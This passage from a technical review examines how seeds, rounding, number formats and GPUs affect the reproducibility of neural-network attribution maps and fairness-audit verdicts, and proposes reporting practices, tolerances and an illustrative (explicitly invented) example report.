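$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S^{(k)}(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}S^{(k)}(x)\right)$$

Averaging the gradient maps of several retrained networks gives the gradient of an ensemble that averages their scores. The same holds for integrated gradients with a shared baseline, but not for absolute values of gradients or for Grad-CAM, whose last step is a ReLU. The average map explains a single deployed network only if that network resembles the ensemble. If half the networks recognise a dog by its ears and half by its snout, the average map highlights both, although no network uses both. Publishing the spread across networks along with the average would reveal this disagreement.

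In Black and colleagues' *selective ensembles*, the models vote on a label, and the ensemble abstains when the vote is too close. With ten models per ensemble, trained from different seeds, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels. They abstained on 3% to 6% of inputs for six datasets and on 29% for German Credit. The method's guarantee of consistency covers only labels, but averaging the models' gradients roughly doubled the maps' agreement on key measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles gave more similar explanations on five financial datasets.

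### An experiment that isolates rounding

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fixes the seed and the data, lets only the arithmetic vary during training, and compares the attribution maps. Zhuang and colleagues' set-up comes closest, and it needs only a few additions:

1. Save the initial weights, the order of the training examples and all random draws, and load them in every run.
2. Train two control models with deterministic settings on one machine. If their weights don't match bit for bit, something else still varies.
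3. Train at least ten models with the deterministic settings off and everything else unchanged.
4. Train the same number with deterministic settings on and a new seed for each.
5. Compute all maps on one machine in FP32 or FP64, for the same inputs and a class chosen in advance.
6. Measure each map's distance from the control model's map, and compare the two groups with each other and with the fixed-weights noise floor.

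Training another group of models with deterministic settings on a different type of GPU would show the effect of changing hardware. Saving the weights at several points during training would show when the maps begin to diverge.

Ten models form 45 pairs, but these aren't independent measurements because the pairs share models. Chen and colleagues derive a limit that avoids this problem. With four models per group, the probability that the distances from the control would fall into two separate ranges is at most 1 in 35 if the source of variation made no difference.

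Rounding probably changes the maps nearly as much as a new seed does, at least for deep image classifiers, since it changes their predictions nearly that much. Black and colleagues' results give a reason for doubt. They removed one training example, which is a larger change than a rounding error, and the maps still agreed well on several datasets.

### A defect or a correct report

Whether variation between retrained models counts against an explanation depends on what the map is for. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant needs a map of that model. If another training run would have produced a model that relied on other inputs, that model's map should be different. A pathologist who trains a classifier to learn which tissue features predict a tumour's growth is not interested in any single network, so variation from the seed is noise. Ye and Farnia make the same distinction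 when they recommend fidelity for debugging and stability for discovery.

Even for the bank, different maps don't prove that two models work differently. Black and colleagues suggest that they do, but their theorem weakens this inference by showing that gradients are only loosely related to labels. The maps may differ only because the models respond differently to tiny input changes that never matter in practice.

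Hiding parts of the input can help to determine whether a difference between two models' maps reflects a difference between the models. Suppose one model's map highlights a dog's ears and the other's highlights the snout. If hiding the ears lowers the first model's score much more than the second's, and hiding the snout lowers the second's much more than the first's, the maps reflect a real difference. If both scores fall equally each time, the difference between the maps has little to do with how the models recognise dogs. Rabbi and colleagues ran a similar check on quantised models, but none of the studies of retrained models described here included one.

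Someone who can't obtain the original weights can still test whether the published map is typical of the training procedure. They can train several new models and check whether the published map is further from every new map than the new maps are from one another. By Chen and colleagues' argument, a map from an ordinary run would stand out this way with probability at most $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of new models. Four new models therefore give a bound of 1 in 5, and lowering it to 1 in 20 takes 19.

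## What to record and report

To reproduce an attribution map, a reader needs to know which quantity the original program computed and what arithmetic it used. A 2026 checklist for explanations mainly covers the quantity. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) propose a way to report the arithmetic, but their proposal is for fairness audits, and their experiments measured predictions and decisions, not attribution maps.

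### What existing checklists cover

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. They derive it from five choices that define a method:

| Choice | Question it settles | Affected methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | What does it mean for an input to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What does the method compare the input with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
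| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients and its guided variant |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, random masks |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity does the method distribute backwards? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Leaving out one of these choices can make a map impossible to interpret. For example, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of most scores. They don't regard this as a failure of the method if the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the map as the only correct one.

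The five choices determine the result in exact arithmetic, but they don't specify the number format or reduction order. A researcher should report these too. Changing the baseline changes what the explanation measures, but BF16 and FP32 maps of the same weights estimate the same gradient, and the BF16 map is usually less accurate.

According to Zhang and Chu, numerical precision is missing from New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools, US guidance on model risk in banks, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on changes to AI-enabled medical devices. The device guidance does count new hardware as a change.

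### A fairness audit that varied the arithmetic

A fairness audit compares how a model treats different groups, for example the shares of men and of women it selects. Zhang and Chu kept the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed and varied the *numerical execution contract*, their term for the number formats, the rounding, the precision of each product, and the order and precision of summation.

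The experiments used public data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted decision trees and Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters that chose between two answers for each record. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, was added later.

Some experiments kept the stored weights byte-identical and changed only the calculation, so any effect came from the arithmetic. Others used reduced-precision configurations that companies commonly deploy, such as BF16, 8-bit floating point (FP8) and 8-bit weights. These can also change the weights, the kernels or the serving software, so any effect can be attributed only to the configuration as a whole.

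A model selects a record if its score reaches the threshold. As with the prediction margins described earlier, rounding can change a decision only if the score lies very close to that threshold, and few do. The table shows how many of Qwen3-4B's 204,204 decisions differed from those in FP64:

| Arithmetic | GPU | Changed decisions | GPU-hours per million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP64 | H100 | Reference | 11.30 |
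| FP32, TF32 off | H100 | 0 | 12.17 |
| TF32 | H100 | 41 | 2.81 |
| TF32 | RTX 4090 | 39 | 9.71 |
| BF16, ordinary PyTorch software | H100 | 586 | 1.61 |
| BF16, vLLM serving software | H100 | 448 | 3.71 |
| FP8, vLLM serving software | H100 | 3,654 | 3.55 |

The two TF32 counts are similar, but the decisions that changed often differed between the GPUs. The reported overlap of 0.38 means that only about 22 changed on both. The times include only forward passes, and batching and attention kernels varied between rows. Still, FP64 was no slower than strict FP32 on the H100, which is useful for reference runs. The H100's matrix units can multiply in FP64 as fast as its ordinary units can in FP32, but most GPUs can't do this.

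A model passed one of the several kinds of test used in the audits if the gap in selection rates between groups was at most 0.05. Changing only the arithmetic altered none of the verdicts under the unweighted tests that Zhang and Chu had planned in advance. There were 84 verdicts for each language model and 144 for the logistic regression, the neural network and rankings of the simpler models.

An additional analysis weighted the census records to represent the population. With these weights, one gap was 0.04999 in the reference but 0.0501 and 0.0503 with TF32 on the two Nvidia GPUs, which changed a pass to a fail. Some alternative significance tests also changed a verdict, so the finding that no verdict changed holds for the planned tests but not for every reasonable test.

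The reduced-precision deployments changed more results. For Qwen3-4B and the simpler models, they changed 6 pass-or-fail verdicts, the outcomes of 5 significance tests and 2 equivalence tests, and 12 rankings. Four of Qwen3-4B's five changes came from the readmission data, where it predicted little better than chance. No deployment changed a verdict under the *four-fifths rule*, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact.

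The clearest case was the larger model's employment audit by sex. Its *equalized-odds gap* is the larger of two differences between groups, one in true-positive rates and one in false-positive rates:

| Configuration | Share selected | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32, TF32 off | 44.7% | 0.0567 | 0.0515 |
| BF16, vLLM | 46.1% | 0.0516 | 0.0464 |
| FP8, vLLM | 54.4% | 0.0417 | 0.0394 |
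| FP8, vLLM, cutoff adjusted | 44.7% | 0.0541 | 0.0481 |

The model failed both tests in FP32 and passed both in FP8, but it also selected many more people in FP8. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that FP8 selected as many people as FP32, the model failed the selection-rate test again. The 95% sampling interval for the FP32 selection-rate gap was 0.043 to 0.070, so even without any rounding, it was unclear whether the gap exceeded 0.05. Zhang and Chu conclude that the verdict depends on the configuration, not that FP8 is fairer.

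All three FP8 runs gave identical bits, so repeating the deployed configuration would not have revealed the problem. Retraining the small neural network with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts, a larger effect than changing only the arithmetic.

### The audit stability protocol and attribution maps

Zhang and Chu turn their method into a six-step *audit stability protocol*. The last column is a proposed adaptation to attribution maps, which nobody seems to have tested:

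| Step | Fairness audit | Attribution map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare | Before scoring, list the permitted configurations, groups, tests and claim | Also list the method, its settings, the explained output and the rule for the conclusion |
| Check | Read back the precision settings, compare a test product with FP64 and log the kernels | Include the kernels of the backward pass |
| Score | Run every configuration at least twice, in separate processes | Compute the map the same way |
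| Measure | Count changed decisions and record the range of each statistic | Record the differences between maps and the range of the statistic behind the conclusion |
| Classify | Call a verdict robust if every run agrees, and otherwise contract-dependent | Classify the conclusion the same way |
| Resolve | If the verdict depends on the configuration, audit the deployed one or permit fewer | Recompute the map in higher precision or narrow the claim |

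The range in the fourth step is the *stability interval*. For a statistic $M$, it runs from the smallest to the largest value over every run $r$ of every permitted configuration $c$:

$$\left[\min_{c,r} M_{c,r},\ \max_{c,r} M_{c,r}\right]$$

In the employment audit, the selection-rate gap had a stability interval of 0.0567–0.0568 with FP32 and TF32. Adding the BF16 and FP8 deployments widened the interval to 0.0417–0.0568, which includes the limit of 0.05. The interval applies only to the listed configurations.

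The second step matters because the name of a setting can be misleading. On AMD's MI350X GPU, PyTorch's TF32 setting split most products into three BF16 products, keeping about 17 bits of each input, instead of computing in TF32. On an Apple M5, Apple's MLX framework by default cut FP32 inputs to 10 fraction bits before most matrix products. The vLLM software's automatic setting loads an FP32 model in FP16.

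A test matrix product like the one described earlier reveals such differences. In the employment audit, its relative error was 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ with TF32 off and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with TF32 on. A researcher can report this error alongside the TF32 setting.

Two repetitions may be too few. With BF16 in vLLM, the larger model's first two runs matched bit for bit, but a third changed four decisions. Even a careful record can be incomplete. Zhang and Chu require kernel library versions and batching settings, but acknowledge that none of their runs recorded the library versions and their vLLM runs didn't record the batching settings.

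The protocol requires the auditor to choose the permitted configurations before scoring, because a company could otherwise pick one that passes. A developer could similarly compute explanation maps in several formats and publish the most convenient one.

It also separates a claim about one deployment from a claim that the result holds across several. A report on an attribution map should make the same distinction, because showing that a map is repeatable on one server requires much less evidence than showing that it is the same on any current GPU.

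Three parts of the protocol need more care with attribution maps:

- **The FP32 control.** FP32 changed none of Qwen3-4B's decisions, but this doesn't show that its gradients would be equally stable. The FP32 maps need their own comparison with FP64, or the noise test described earlier.
- **The deployed configuration.** Auditing it makes sense for decisions, because it produces the decisions that affect people. But a deployed model usually computes no gradients. If it stores its weights in BF16, an FP32 gradient of those same weights is normally a better description of the model than a BF16 gradient.
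- **The sampling interval.** This applies to a conclusion about many inputs, such as "the classifier usually relies on the background". A map of one photograph has no sampling interval.

Zhang and Chu suggest saving time by rescoring only records close to the threshold, but they haven't validated this. An auditor could likewise recompute only the maps whose conclusions depend on a near tie. This is riskier for maps because gradient errors can differ greatly between inputs. A few badly conditioned cases could lie far from the threshold in the original run and would therefore be skipped.

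### What recent papers disclose

Four recent papers illustrate different levels of disclosure. They are too few to show what is typical, and one measured activations rather than attributions.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares attribution methods for tabular data and includes a completed reproducibility checklist from the AutoML Conference. It describes the methods in detail, including the 50 steps, right-endpoint rule, baseline and explained class used for integrated gradients. The checklist lists four seeds and cuDNN's deterministic mode, but describes the hardware only as one Nvidia GPU per run, except for the retraining experiments, where it specifies an A100. It gives no library versions or precision settings, so a reader can't tell whether matrix products on the A100 used FP32 or TF32.

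The paper reports standard deviations over the four seeds, but these can't replace a noise floor. Each seed produced new data and a new model, so the spread combines several sources of variation that are probably much larger than rounding.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, a paper on language-model attributions, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report the exact GPU model, the CUDA version and the driver. They name PyTorch but not its version, and they base their results on a single run. A reader could use the same GPU but would not know how much the scores vary between runs.

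In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) list the GPU for each phase of the work, along with library versions and seeds. They also report a "small numerical drift" in hidden states between three GPU types and different library versions. They don't give the size of the drift, which would be one of the most useful details for someone repeating the work.

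Yauw and colleagues argue that the drift doesn't affect their conclusions. Their check repeated a later step of the analysis on saved hidden states, so it can't show what would happen if another GPU computed those states. A test of cross-platform agreement has to start from the original input.

Published code can reveal settings that a paper omits. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) share the code for *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* and propose a score with no parameters to choose, which they expect to improve reproducibility. The score, which needs no gradients, compares the log-probability of a response given the whole prompt with its log-probability when one token is unknown.

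Having no parameters removes one source of disagreement, but floating-point error can still change the score. If the two log-probabilities are −52.30 and −52.31, the score is 0.01. An error of 0.01 in either of them could double the score or reduce it to zero.

### Identical bits or a declared tolerance

The best argument for requiring identical bits is that a checksum can verify the match, so nobody has to choose a similarity measure or a tolerance. The check also detects a wrong file, an unnoticed software upgrade or a small programming error that a tolerance would let through. Such a check is valuable when the parties don't trust each other, for instance when a regulator checks a map that a company submitted.

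The requirement is hard to meet on different hardware because it takes special kernels that may be slow or unavailable. Checking for a match also doesn't measure how large a difference is, and matching results can still be inaccurate, as the FP8 deployment illustrates.

A declared tolerance works with ordinary software, and people can still apply it years later, when the original GPU is unavailable. It can also refer directly to the conclusion. But it can fail when the conclusion depends on a threshold. For example, the weighted gap of 0.04999 moved by at most about 0.0003, which is within a tolerance of 0.001, but the verdict changed.

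A tolerance $\tau$ on the statistic behind a conclusion therefore has a lower and an upper limit. Let $F$ be the largest change that arithmetic alone causes in the statistic, and $m$ the distance between its published value and the threshold. A useful tolerance satisfies

$$F \le \tau < m$$

If $\tau$ is smaller than $F$, correct reruns can fail. If $\tau$ is at least $m$, a rerun can pass and still support the opposite conclusion. For the weighted gap, $F$ was about 0.0003 and $m$ was only 0.00001, so no tolerance avoids both problems. Researchers should then report the conclusion as undecided at that precision or recompute the gap with more precise arithmetic.

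Statistics based on small counts need wider tolerances because they change in jumps. For example, a percentage based on the 20 most important words in a document can change by 5 points when one word is replaced. Zhang and Chu found that a single changed decision moved 30 of their 90 statistics for the simpler models by more than 0.001. They recommend tolerances that reflect the number of records behind each statistic.

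For most attribution maps, it makes sense to require identical bits when the original machine repeats the calculation with the same software, and to allow differences within a set tolerance in all other cases. The author should set the tolerance before anyone runs the comparison on a second machine. When a dispute depends on the last digit, both parties can agree to use a library that fixes the order of every sum.

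### An example report

The following report combines the checklist, the audit protocol and the tests from earlier sections. It isn't an existing standard, and all its values are invented. The checksums are shortened to eight characters; a real report would give them in full.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Conclusion tested | At least 60% of the positive importance for "golden retriever" lies inside the dog's outline |
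| Scope | One photograph, fixed weights, the two GPUs listed below |
| Model | ResNet-50 in evaluation mode, FP32 weights, SHA-256 `3f9a61c2` |
| Input | Preprocessed FP32 array, 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, SHA-256 `7be04d18` |
| Outline | Binary mask, 224 × 224, SHA-256 `a25c90f7` |
| Explained output | Logit 207, chosen before the first run |
| Method | Integrated gradients, midpoint rule, 64 steps |
| Baseline | Black after normalisation, SHA-256 `e816b3da` |
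| Completeness | Scores sum to within 0.4% of the required total |
| Random draws | None |
| Processing of scores | Signed sum over colour channels, then positive values only; no smoothing or rescaling |
| Hardware | Machine A: Nvidia H100, 80 GB. Machine B: Nvidia RTX 4090, 24 GB |
| Software on both machines | Python 3.12.15, PyTorch 2.14.1, CUDA 13.0, cuDNN 9.24.0, driver 595.71.05; full package list attached |
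| Precision | FP32 for both passes and the running total; TF32 off |
| Precision check | Relative error of a test matrix product against FP64: 4 × 10⁻⁷ on both machines |
| Repeatability settings | Deterministic algorithms on; kernel selection by timing off; `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` |
| Batch size | 16 for the published map; 32 also tested |
| Runs | Five per machine and batch size, each in a fresh process |
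| Reference run | FP64 on a CPU, with the same weights and input converted from FP32 |
| Same-machine result | Identical bits in all five runs at each batch size |
| Map checksums, batch size 16 | Machine A: `91c47e05`. Machine B: `d07e2b6c` |
| Noise floor | Largest relative L2 difference between machines: 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Numerical error | Largest relative L2 difference from the reference: 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
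| Share inside the outline | Reference: 64.02%. All runs: 64.01% to 64.03% |
| Tolerance | 0.5 percentage points on this share, set before the runs on machine B |
| Result | The conclusion held in all 20 runs. The machines agreed within the tolerance but not bit for bit |
| Not tested | Other GPUs, 16-bit formats, other photographs, retrained models |

Here the arithmetic changes the share by at most 0.02 percentage points, and the share is about 4 points above the threshold. The tolerance of 0.5 points lies between these two figures. A second person can check the files first, then compare their own share with 64.02%, even on a GPU that the report doesn't list. Agreement on such a GPU would extend the evidence to a third machine.

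Other methods need a few more entries. A SmoothGrad report would include the noise level, the number of samples and a checksum of the saved noise. A report on a language model would add the exact token sequence, the padded length and the attention implementation. For a model with compressed weights, the report should also state whether the checksum was computed from the compressed file or from the unpacked weights.
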